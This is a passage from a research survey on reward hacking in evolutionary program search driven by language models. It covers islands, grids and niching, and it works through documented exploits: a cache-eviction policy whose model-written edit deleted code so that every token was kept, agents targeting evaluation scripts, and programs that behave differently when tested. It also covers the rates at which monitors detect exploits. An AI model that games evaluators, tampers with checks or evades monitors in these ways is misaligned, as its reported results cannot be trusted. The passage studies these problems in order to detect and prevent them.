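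A population may look varied in this way when language models write the mutations. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result so that selection played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Ordinary random mutation had no comparable effect. If the same model mutates every niche, its tendencies may lead separate niches to the same loophole, though the experiment tracked program structure and did not look for exploits. Using several models might not help much, since *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that exploits depended far more on the task's structure than on which of 17 models attempted it.

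Yu and colleagues report a similar case from running the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that evolves its own code, on tasks that involved repairing security bugs. They repeatedly found descendants that had hard-coded the scoring tasks. One treated every bug as an out-of-bounds read in text decoding, another contained a series of fixes for out-of-bounds writes, and a third was written for a particular memory-allocation error. None of the system's gain in security carried over to unfamiliar kinds of crash. A code distance would count these as three different solutions, and an output distance probably would too, because they write different repairs. But all three exploited the same loophole, which was that the search accepted candidates on the same tasks it was optimising.

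### Damage to something every candidate shares

Niching assumes that a candidate's score depends on that candidate, but an exploit can break this assumption. Lehman and colleagues describe a GenProg experiment that scored programs by how closely their output matched target files stored on disk. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores, but inspection showed that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and after that the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all of its peers.

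No distance measure would have helped, because the peers' code and outputs had not changed. Once every score is the same, fitness sharing gives each niche an equal number of places, whether its programs work or not. Under crowding, keeping the parent in a tie again preserves the working programs but stops the search. If the child replaces the parent in a tie, and one child in five still runs but no longer does the job, only about 11 of 100 working lineages are intact after ten generations, and about one after 20.

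The remedy is to keep candidates away from the files that score them. Yu and colleagues run each evaluation in an isolated container and restore the scoring files after every edit. When they removed these protections, the agent immediately targeted the evaluation script, and the run's reported scores were 100% on every measure.

### Whether a useful distance presupposes the exploit

Brown's paradox about the radius also applies to the distance measure. To separate exploits from intended solutions reliably, the designer seems to need to know what an exploit does differently, and a designer who knows that can usually fix the evaluator. In the sorting example, a test that the output contains the same numbers as the input would give B a score of zero, and no niche would be necessary.

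Existing work gives this objection some support. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) found that most behaviour distances in that field compare a few traits that the experimenter already considered relevant to the task, often describing only how a trial ended. Work on detecting exploits in language models also often relies on prior knowledge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) detects exploits reliably by planting loopholes in advance, and *hacktrace* (2026) trains its monitors on labelled examples. Yu and colleagues tested their filter for overfitted harnesses on flaws they had inserted themselves, and acknowledge that this does not show how it handles flaws nobody thought of.

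But a designer needs to know which output is right to write a test, and only how to tell two outputs apart to define a distance. In the sorting example, the output distance separated B from A without any rule about what sorting means. Mistakes in a distance can also do less harm. If a detector wrongly flags an honest program, the designer may throw it out. If a distance based on run time wrongly separates A from C, each gets its own niche, and the places held by honest programs rise from about 9 in 100 to 17.

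Generic signals would have revealed many of the recorded exploits. B can be recognised by the size of its output. Lehman and colleagues report that when the score limited processor time, GenProg also produced programs that slept forever, which measuring elapsed time would reveal. One evolved lens system contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. In the cache-policy search described in the next section, the exploit skipped part of the task, so measuring the share attempted would have revealed it. Exploits like these are visible because they skip work or go to extremes. Skipped work is probably common, since loopholes tend to be easier to reach than real solutions. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) adds sudden jumps in score and impossible scores to these warning signs, along with checksums that reveal tampering with the evaluator.

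Generic signals work less well when an exploit resembles honest work. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) notes that on multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess and a reasoned answer produce the same output. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a monitor given only an agent's actions and their results caught 44% of exploits at a 5% false-positive rate.

Candidates may also behave differently while the evaluator is measuring them. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that outpaced its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying. A behaviour distance computed in that test would have grouped the fastest copiers with programs that couldn't copy at all. When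 Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, the programs only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, and so passed by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

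## Islands and archives in program search by language models

In the newest evolutionary searches, a language model writes the mutations. The system shows the model a parent program and a few others and asks for an improved version. An evaluator scores the result, and a database stores it and selects programs for later prompts. AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025) works this way, as do many systems modelled on it. Most of them keep lineages apart without computing a sharing radius or niche count. They store each program on one of several islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately, and often in one cell of a grid on that island.

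*ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the AlphaEvolve paper mentions both techniques without giving details. The rules are easier to follow in OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation.

### Islands, grid cells and parents

OpenEvolve produces each new program in roughly these steps:

1. Choose an island and pick a parent from it.
2. Give the language model the parent and a few other programs as inspiration, and let it write a changed version.
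3. Score the new program, after discarding it if it fails the evaluator's validity checks.
4. Assign the new program to its parent's island.
5. Measure its features, usually the length of its code and how much the code differs from that of other programs. Each feature has a number of bins, and the combination of bins determines the program's cell in the island's grid.
6. Store the program in that cell if the cell is empty or if the program scores higher than the occupant.
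7. At regular intervals, copy each island's best programs to its neighbours. The islands form a ring.

The grid comes from MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) list OpenEvolve's official settings in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. The search uses five islands of at most five programs each, and after every 50 new programs each island copies its top tenth to the adjacent islands. The parent comes from the top fifth of scores with probability 0.7 and otherwise from the rest.

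The three sorting programs are each 20 lines long. If diversity in such a grid is the average number of lines in which a program differs from the other two, the insertion sort A and its empty-list copy B both get 9.5, and the merge sort C gets 18. A and B therefore share a cell, and B takes it because it scores ten times as high. C keeps its own cell until the model makes the same one-line change to C. A copy of B padded with lines that never run can also take over a cell for longer programs.

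*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026), a system for evolving cosmology software, uses the score as a third feature. An honest program and an exploit therefore never compete for a cell if their scores fall in different bins. This works best against exploits with extremely high scores, the ones that defeat fitness sharing. It fails when the exploit scores only slightly more than the honest program.

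### What these rules share with classical niching

A grid cell resembles a niche under clearing with a capacity of one, because it keeps only its best member. But the cell has fixed borders and a reserved place, so exploits in other cells cannot displace its program, however many there are. The grid also resembles crowding, because a new program competes only with the cell's current program and replaces it if it scores higher by any margin.

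However, a program can keep its cell for a whole run and rarely become a parent. On an island of five programs led by an exploit, OpenEvolve's official settings choose the exploit as parent 70% of the time and each of the others 7.5% of the time, whether the exploit scores 1.01 or 10 billion. *CodeEvolve* (2025) offers a gentler option of picking parents uniformly from the filled cells. A lineage of intended solutions that holds nine of 20 filled cells then supplies 45% of the parents.

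Some systems have islands but no grid. If an island holds five programs and always drops the lowest scorer, copies of one exploit fill it after about five new programs on average, assuming perfect copying and the 70% rule. Intended solutions can then survive only on the other islands.

Islands need no distance measure. If the system generates programs for five islands in turn, a lineage of intended solutions on its own island receives a fifth of the new programs, however high an exploit scores on another island. Under NEAT's quotas, a species of intended solutions receives only an eleventh of the offspring if it competes with a single species of exploits that score ten times as high. An island therefore protects intended solutions better than a species does, but only while it stays isolated.

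Migration ends that isolation. With five islands in a ring, an exploit reaches both neighbouring islands at the next migration and the other two at the one after. At OpenEvolve's official migration interval, it reaches all five within 100 new programs. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, instead periodically wiped its weaker islands and restarted them from programs on the stronger ones. Under that rule, an island with only intended solutions is among the first to be wiped if its best score is lower than those of neighbouring islands with exploits.

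Shared archives also connect the islands. *ThetaEvolve* describes an elite archive in OpenEvolve that collects the top programs from all islands and supplies some of the parents. If such an archive admits a program only when the program scores higher than the archive's worst member, as MadEvolve's does, it behaves like the (μ+1) algorithm. Once exploits fill it, an intended solution that scores lower than all of them cannot enter.

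Some designers have loosened these connections. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a search for programs that solve visual puzzles. It uses two islands of 4,000 programs that never exchange members, to keep them from ending in the same local optimum. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the system offers each island the best programs from its two neighbours, and the coding agent decides whether to use them. An exploit would still be among the first programs offered, because the system ranks them by score.

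With no exchange, islands behave like the independent lineages of deterministic crowding. If each of K islands finds the exploit during the run with probability q, the probability that at least one never finds it is 1 − q^K. For five islands, that is 97% when q is 0.5 and 41% when q is 0.9. With 12 islands and q at 0.9, it is 72%. These numbers assume that the islands search independently, which is doubtful when the same model writes every mutation. In the mutation experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, the median chain of 300 steps passed through only about ten distinct program structures.

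### The cache-eviction runs

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, give the most detailed account of an exploit in such a search. When a language model reads a prompt, it caches numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or piece of a word) and uses them as it writes. The cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy is a program that scores each token's importance and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

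Poudel and colleagues evolved such policies with OpenEvolve. Each island had a grid with two features, code length and the distance between code embeddings. The evaluator checked that a policy ran, then tested it on a small part of RULER, a benchmark that measures how well a model finds and uses information in long texts. Policies that passed then got a larger test. With its full cache, the Llama model in these experiments scored 95.7.

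Poudel and colleagues' best policy, which adds up three measures of how much attention a token receives, scored 84.6 with 88% of the cache discarded. It came from a run that started with those three measures. To test whether evolution could find this family of policies from a distant starting point, they also ran five searches of 500 iterations each from an older policy with five other measures. The first search used three islands, and the other four used 9 to 12 islands and larger populations.

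| Islands | Population | Sampling temperature of the model | Migration | Best score reported | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.7 | 15% every 20 generations | 73.4 | |
| 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 25% every 10 generations | 28.9 | |
| 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 25% every 10 generations | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 25% every 10 generations | 20.6 | |
| 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 30% every 5 generations | 95.6 | 27.0 |

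The temperature controls how random the model's choices are. The score of 73.4 is for discarding 83% of the cache, and the corrected scores are for discarding 88%.

Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6, almost as high as with no compression. Poudel and colleagues found that both policies kept every token. The original policy's selection code called a function that rearranges the token positions so that the k best come last, and then took the last k. In both runs, the language model had deleted the five characters that take the last k, so the policy returned every position. The evaluator did not count the positions returned. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 70.6 for the best existing method they tested.

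Islands and grids could do little against this exploit. Deleting five characters turns any policy that selects tokens this way into the exploit, however the policy scores them. That deletion barely changes a program's length or embedding, so the exploit probably fell in the same cell as its non-exploiting parent and replaced it.

An exploit like this also removes selection pressure on the rest of the program. Once a policy keeps everything, its importance scores no longer affect the benchmark result, so later mutations can damage them without lowering that result. That may partly explain the 27.0, though two runs with no reported exploit ended at 28.9 and 20.6.

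The third case came from a longer search with 12 islands, a population of 600 and 1,500 iterations. Poudel and colleagues started three such runs, but two stalled before saving any results. At iteration 1073 of the remaining run, the best program was an honest policy that used the same three measures as the best known policy, with different weights. It scored 90.7 on the larger test with 83% of the cache discarded, against 91.2 for the best known policy. At iteration 1264, a program with a score of 95.6 took the lead. It came from a different lineage on another island and had also lost the five characters.

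This time the model deleted code it was not supposed to touch. Comments in the program marked the editable part, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and its code for applying edits didn't enforce them. The honest lineage had kept the protected code intact by accident.

Poudel and colleagues write that the search discarded the honest program, but they don't explain which rule removed it. Under the grid rule, only a higher-scoring program in the same cell could have replaced it, such as a migrant exploit or one of its descendants. Using the score as a third feature might not have helped, because with ten equal bins from 0 to 100, scores of 90.7 and 95.6 fall in the same bin.

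The table cannot show whether more islands help or hurt, because population, temperature and migration changed along with the number of islands. The runs with more islands also exchanged programs more often. If each island passes programs to one neighbour, as in Poudel and colleagues' pseudocode, a program needs two migrations (40 generations) to reach all three islands in the first run and 11 migrations (55 generations) to reach all 12 in the last. The 12 islands were therefore only slightly more isolated than the three.

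The sample is also only five runs, two of which ended with the exploit. If the settings made no difference, the three-island run would still have had a three-in-five chance of avoiding it. Poudel and colleagues dealt with the loophole by making the evaluator reject any policy that keeps the wrong number of tokens.

### An audit of 600 runs

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) come closer to giving a rate in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They wanted to compare the tokens used by evolutionary search with those used by asking a model for thousands of independent programs. They ran three search methods on five tasks, 40 times each, with 200 iterations per run, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the programs. The methods were OpenEvolve, with its islands and archive; EvoX, which evolves its own rule for selecting parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it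 goes.

On one task, transaction scheduling, the best program scored five times the baseline of independent samples but scheduled only three of the 300 transactions. Oved and colleagues therefore re-ran programs from the searches to check whether each had done the whole job. They went through each search in order and re-ran a program only if its score would beat the best valid one so far, which took about six checks per search instead of 200.

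| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program was an exploit | Search methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | None of 40 with EvoX |
| Cloudcast, sending data between cloud regions cheaply | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 | Not broken down |
| Cloudcast | A plan that misreports its own price | 2 of 113 | At least one with EvoX |
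| PRISM, scheduling requests to language models | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | At least one with each method |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

Seven of the Cloudcast winners failed to run again, which leaves 113. The two tasks without exploits are geometry problems. In circle packing, the program fits circles into a square, and in the Heilbronn problem it places points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three points is as large as possible. Both evaluators check that the output is valid before scoring it. For PRISM, the logs recorded the share of requests answered, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the 22 exploits without re-running anything.

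Oved and colleagues do not report how the three transaction-scheduling exploits split between OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve. Each must have had at least one, because removing exploits lowered the results of both, from 1.14 to 1.02 times the baseline for OpenEvolve and from 5.06 to 1.02 for AdaEvolve. EvoX had none on this task, but this is weak evidence that it is less prone to the exploit, since it would have none 29% of the time even if all three methods were equally prone.

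Exploits were rare on this task, but once one appeared it spread widely. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. An archive that distinguished programs by their text would have counted 69 different solutions. In three runs, the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive, and Oved and colleagues excluded those runs from the comparison because there was no valid program to replace it. Some non-exploiting schedules may have survived further down, but the audit did not count them.

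Which model writes the mutations may also matter. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning transaction schedules they checked were complete, though three Cloudcast winners misreported their price. The drop from three incomplete schedules with GPT-5 mini to none could easily be chance. If the two models were equally prone to this exploit, all three cases would come from GPT-5 mini about one time in eight.

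Exploits can change how well a search method appears to perform. Before the audit, AdaEvolve seemed to beat independent sampling fivefold on transaction scheduling, but afterwards its advantage was 2%. On Cloudcast, one program with a false price had raised EvoX's advantage from 5% to 8%.

### Islands that end up alike

Islands can become alike even without an exploit. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer used five islands, a grid over three features and a global archive of top programs, but in several early runs all the islands converged on nearly identical programs. By default, MadEvolve passes the top tenth of each island's programs to the next island in a ring every five generations, so a successful program can reach all five islands in 20 generations. The runs Li, Zang and Münchmeyer report lasted 233 to 1,165 generations.

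They reduced the problem by adjusting how often the islands exchange programs and how many they exchange, how freely the system tries different language models, and how it mixes small edits with complete rewrites. Test runs of 30 to 50 generations were enough to reveal the problem. They do not give separate results for each change, so it is unclear how much of the convergence came from migration and how much from the models' tendencies.

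MadEvolve also found an exploit when the task was to reconstruct the distribution of matter in the early universe from its distribution today. The score at first weighted accuracy equally at all distance scales, and the evolved programs gave up accuracy at large scales, where the scientifically useful signal lies, for small gains at the others. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer stopped this by adding a penalty for poor large-scale results. They don't report whether any island still held programs with good large-scale accuracy before the change.

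A grid also depends on whatever assigns programs to its cells. Dharna and colleagues cite 2024 work in which language models manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better.

### Studies that come close to a controlled comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the island and archive settings, held everything else fixed and counted the exploits, which is what it would take to learn how those settings affect exploits. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) removed island migration from a search but measured the effect on performance. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) separates OpenEvolve's components, including islands and the grid, but, as Oved and colleagues note, does not audit the resulting programs.

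Ishibashi and colleagues did count exploits. Their system, Vesper, has five islands and no grid, and its coding agents can run and debug programs before submitting them. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, for which the best human result is 2.634. A second agent inspected each candidate, and the system barred those it flagged from becoming parents. Without this check, the highest scores in the runs with the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, were above 10 billion. The audit by Oved and colleagues found no exploits on circle packing, so the loophole came from Vesper's scoring, not from the task.

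Ishibashi and colleagues also varied whether agents could look up the history of all the islands. The table shows the results with the stronger model, averaged over two runs.

| Access to other islands' history | Programs | Flagged as exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 568 | 92 | 16.6% |
| No | 338 | 26 | 7.8% |

Two runs per setting are too few to tell whether sharing the history between islands helped agents find the loophole, and Ishibashi and colleagues do not discuss the difference between the settings. If sharing did help, that would be a reason to keep islands strictly apart. The database stored only programs that had passed the inspection, so agents could copy an exploit from it only if the inspection had missed it. The weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, produced no flagged programs under either setting.

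The runs without inspection offer some evidence of coexistence. After excluding every score above 3, Ishibashi and colleagues found a best packing of 2.63599, matching the best runs with inspection. Valid packings therefore reached a record score in a pair of runs where an exploit scored billions of times more. But the packing and the exploit could come from different runs, and the packing may have appeared before the exploit. An exploit with a plausible score, such as 2.7, would also have passed the cutoff.

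In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared three search strategies using the same coding agents: a tree search that can branch from its highest-scoring program, a single chain of revisions, and a chain that always keeps the best version so far. Their 30 tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel, each have visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine those features. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far a program fits the visible tests without meeting the specification.

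The branching search did best on the hidden tests with OpenAI's Codex, but it had the largest gap with another agent, OpenCode. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies. Branching alone therefore gave no consistent protection. None of the strategies used islands or a grid, so the experiment doesn't test whether those would do better. The gap also includes honest but incomplete work, such as features that work alone but fail together.

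*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) looks at diversity in how the model writes each new program. In its searches for better computer systems code, exploits became more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits. In one search, the model was meant to spread work evenly across the parts of a neural network called experts, but it got a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of them. The paper recommends starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

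Larger edits let the search explore further, but they also lead it to more loopholes. Islands and grids act later, affecting which of the resulting programs survive, so a designer could in principle combine small edits with strict isolation. Small edits can still produce exploits, since the cache-eviction exploit required deleting only five characters.

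## Whether surviving honest solutions make exploits easier to spot

In an audit, a person or a program checks whether a candidate did the intended task. Most of the exploits described so far were found this way, when a supervisor asked for a video or researchers re-ran the winning programs. But a search can produce thousands of candidates, and few designers have time to inspect them all. Niching could help by sorting the candidates into a short list of kinds, and it may also keep honest solutions alive for the auditor to compare with a suspicious one.

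### One inspection per niche

Suppose an exploit makes up 2% of a large population that the algorithm has divided into 20 niches, and an auditor has time to inspect 20 candidates. If the auditor picks them at random, the chance that at least one is the exploit is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and raising that to 95% would take 149 inspections. But if the exploit has a niche to itself, inspecting one candidate from each niche is certain to include it.

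Picking a random member from each niche is certain to find the exploit only if the exploit has a niche to itself, and niche boundaries can fail to separate an exploit from the honest program it came from. If the exploit makes up 2% of the population and shares a niche that holds 5%, the random picks find it 40% of the time. If a one-line edit can turn any program into the exploit, it may make up 2% of every niche, and the chance falls back to 33%. Inspecting the best scorer in each niche instead finds the exploit in both cases, provided that it outscores the other members of its niche.

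The auditor also has to recognise the exploit. The monitor in *Terminal Wrench* caught 44% of exploits and wrongly flagged 5% of honest work. With a monitor that accurate, auditing one candidate per niche would find the exploit 44% of the time, and a random audit would find it 16% of the time. Either audit would also wrongly flag about one honest candidate on average.

The list may also be long, because the number of groups depends heavily on the distance threshold, as it did for Yu and colleagues' agent harnesses.

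### Exploits that stay in the middle of the ranking

Designers usually look first at the best-scoring candidate, because it is the one they want to use. If an exploit has the highest score, they find it on that first inspection, with or without niching. If the exploit has taken over the population, they can find it by inspecting any candidate.

The table compares three audits, assuming the auditor recognises an exploit on sight. Where the exploit has its own niche, its share is the value fitness sharing settles at if the other 19 niches are honest and score 1 each. These figures come from the formulas, not from a run.

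| Where the exploit is | Share of the population | Inspect only the top scorer | Inspect 20 at random | Inspect one at random per niche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, after a takeover | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Own niche, scores 10 | 34% | 100% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Own niche, scores 0.9 | 4.5% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Own niche, scores 0.39 | 2% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Inside one honest niche, not the top scorer | 2% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
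| Spread through all niches, not the top scorer | 2% | 0% | 33% | 33% |

Auditing by niche is clearly better only for exploits that score less than the best honest solution. Without niching, most of these exploits would disappear from the population. Under plain proportional selection, an exploit that scores 0.9 against an honest solution's 1 falls from 50 candidates in a population of 100 to one in about 44 generations. Fitness sharing keeps it indefinitely, apart from chance losses. Niching therefore preserves the exploits that are hardest to notice, and the list of niches helps only if somebody checks it.

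An exploit like this does little harm if the designer uses only the top candidate and the exploit's score never rises. It matters more if the designer wants the whole collection, for example to choose among several designs for a robot.

Exploits with extreme scores often attract attention by themselves. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt evolved software in 1997 to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it found near-perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved software applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. Similarly, Poudel and colleagues probed two cache-eviction policies that scored as well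 as no compression. In both cases, the researchers became suspicious because of what they already knew about the task, so they didn't need a surviving honest solution for comparison. Niching would not have hidden the suspicious scores, because it leaves raw scores unchanged.

The case for niching is stronger when the exploit's score looks plausible, as it did with the student's flying soft robots. Once such exploits take over the population, an auditor has to recognise the problem without an honest solution for comparison.

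### Judging candidates in groups

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, measured how much comparison helps in detecting reward hacks. Their benchmark, TRACE, holds 517 trajectories, records of a coding agent working with a user and software tools. The agent exploits a loophole in 268 of them, for example by altering a test or setting predictions equal to the correct answers. The other 249 are benign. The exploits cover 54 types. An AI agent wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%.

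Deshpande and colleagues asked language models to find exploits in trajectories shown one at a time or in groups of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups. The detection rate here is a macro F1 score, which averages how well a judge identifies exploits and how well it identifies benign work, counting both misses and false alarms, rather than the share of exploits caught. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on this benchmark's mix, so GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on single trajectories and moderately better on groups.

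Claude Opus 4.5 gained most from comparison, improving by 34 percentage points when it judged trajectories in groups of ten. When it judged them one at a time, it never flagged a benign one but missed most of the exploits. Comparison seems to have lowered its threshold for calling a trajectory an exploit.

Deshpande and colleagues also varied the share of benign trajectories in a group from 25% to 90%, and models named the type of exploit more accurately as that share rose. If fitness sharing has settled at 91 exploits and 9 honest solutions, an auditor who draws ten candidates at random will get about one honest solution on average, a lower share than any in that study. Taking one candidate from each of 20 niches, only one of which exploits the loophole, gives a group that is 95% honest. Once exploits have taken over the population, every group consists entirely of exploits.

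The experiment does not test niching. Its generating agent invented a new scenario for each trajectory, so the members of a group were probably not attempts at the same task. Candidates in an evolutionary search all attempt the same task, which should make them easier to compare.

### Comparing one group of runs with another

An auditor can also look for behaviour that is common in one group and rare in others. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that does this for AI agents. It splits each agent's run into single actions and has a language model summarise each one without task-specific details. It then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together, and highlights regions where one group has more actions than the others. A person inspects a few actions from those regions and decides whether they are exploits.

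Zhong and colleagues used the tool on three coding benchmarks. On Commit0, where agents rewrite code deleted from a software library, it revealed a previously unreported exploit in which agents could look up the deleted code in the project's stored history. After the organisers removed that history, the score of the model MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The second benchmark, ImpossibleBench, consists of tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. On the third, SWE-bench, the model iQuest-Coder had copied fixes from the stored history, and this copying accounted for 2.0% of its actions.

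Zhong and colleagues then compared their tool's inspection order with others. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would inspect, up to and including the first confirmed exploit.

| Order of inspection | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions where one group has more actions than the others | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Actions that fit the other groups' clusters worst | 4 | 20 | 87 |
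| Actions as far apart on the map as possible | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Choosing actions for variety alone did worse than choosing at random, although the results varied a lot between trials. Audits by niche may have the same problem, because they also choose for variety. When there are thousands of actions, selecting for variety picks oddities first, whereas the exploits formed tight clusters of similar actions. An audit of 20 niches partly avoids this problem because it covers every niche, but if trivial edits have created hundreds of niches, the auditor could spend most of the time on harmless oddities.

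Comparing groups suits islands better, because an auditor could treat each island as a group and look for behaviour that is common on one and absent from the others. Zhong and colleagues note that their signal weakens when every group shares the exploit, so migration would gradually remove the signal by spreading the exploit. They also note that an exploit found in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. Nobody appears to have tried the method on an evolving population.

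Comparison revealed exploits that a judge missed when it looked at single actions. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the stored history on SWE-bench, it called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit.

A known exploit does not always help a judge find others of the same kind. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions for several language-model judges. With false alarms held at 5%, the share of exploits caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have narrowed what the stronger model looked for.

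### Outliers and odd pairs

Other methods look for unusual candidates without grouping them first. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), language models learned to write responses that a second network, the reward model, scored highly. Responses that gamed the reward model were outliers in its internal representation, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* describes a detector for score tampering that uses ten statistics, such as the variance of the scores and the number of sudden changes. The detector uses an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits data at random and flags points as anomalies if they take few splits to separate from the rest. It is configured on the assumption that about a tenth of the data is anomalous.

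Methods like these rely on exploits being rare, but in an evolving population they often aren't. With 91 exploits and 9 honest solutions, a detector that flags the most unusual tenth would probably flag the honest ones. Niching doesn't prevent this, because a high-scoring exploit still fills most of the population. An auditor could avoid the error by giving each niche equal weight, or by comparing candidates with solutions from before the exploit appeared.

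Pairs of candidates that ought to score alike are another source of evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes searching groups of attempts at the same task for inconsistent grades on identical or closely similar code changes, and using AI judges to check whether successful solutions exploited gaps in the tests. The report gives no detection rates, but the same comparison is easy to apply to sorting programs. The correct insertion sort and the empty-list exploit differ by one line, and their scores differ tenfold. An auditor needs both programs to find such a pair, and an algorithm that puts them in the same niche is likely to discard the honest one.

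How an auditor groups candidates matters as much as how the groups are compared. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems, about a quarter of which contained the answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. To measure effort, they cut each model's written reasoning short at various points, forced it to answer, and recorded how often the answer earned the reward. A model that copied the answer could earn the reward after very little reasoning. They then split the responses into two groups by this measure and asked another language model how the groups differed, and it correctly identified the ID number as the loophole. The same comparison did not reveal the loophole when the groups were formed by a monitor that read the reasoning. The experiment used one simple, planted loophole, but effort should also separate other exploits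 that take less work than the task.

### Lineage records

A lineage record stores each candidate's parent, the edit that produced it, and its score. Any evolutionary search can keep one, with or without niches. Because the record remains after candidates leave the population, an auditor can compare an exploit with its honest ancestors even after the exploit has taken over. This weakens the argument that only niching can supply honest solutions for comparison.

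The record also speeds up the search for the edit that introduced the exploit. Suppose 64 edits separate the first program from an exploiting one, and every descendant of an exploit also exploits the loophole. The auditor inspects the program halfway along. If it is honest, the exploit arose later; if not, it arose at that point or earlier. Each inspection halves the range, so six inspections will find the edit. In the cache-eviction runs, the edit that introduced the exploit deleted five characters.

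Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar procedure on language model training. They gave the judge scoring the model's answers a known bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, so that they could tell when the model began to exploit it. An AI agent then read the training logs without knowing the bias. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what the exploit was, and narrowed down the step at which it began. The agent detected the exploit in all six runs. The exploits began between steps 68 and 478, and the agent's estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that judged each step separately both missed the exploit in three of the six runs. Training changes a single model over time, so the test is closer to following one lineage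 than to auditing a population.

Charles Ofria's work with self-copying programs shows why the source of the record's measurements matters. The programs evolved to "play dead" when they detected his test. Even after he disguised the test, a program could pass by chance if it only sometimes performed the tasks that raised its speed.

More testing would have helped only partly. A program that performs those tasks half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent tests, but one that performs them 1% of the time has a 90% chance. Tracking copying rates along each lineage solved this problem, because a program could no longer pass by appearing slow in a separate test.

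Ofria could remove the programs that this exposed because faster copying was always unwanted. In most searches, though, candidates are meant to outscore their ancestors, so a sudden rise in score along a lineage is a reason to inspect the edit rather than delete the candidate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's removed markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an honest solution and an exploit were in the same archive. The system evolves coding agents (programs that use a language model to edit software) by having them modify their own code. The archive starts with one agent, adds every new one that runs and can still edit code, and never replaces any, so a higher-scoring agent cannot push out a lower-scoring one. The system chooses parents roughly in proportion to their scores but favours those with few children.

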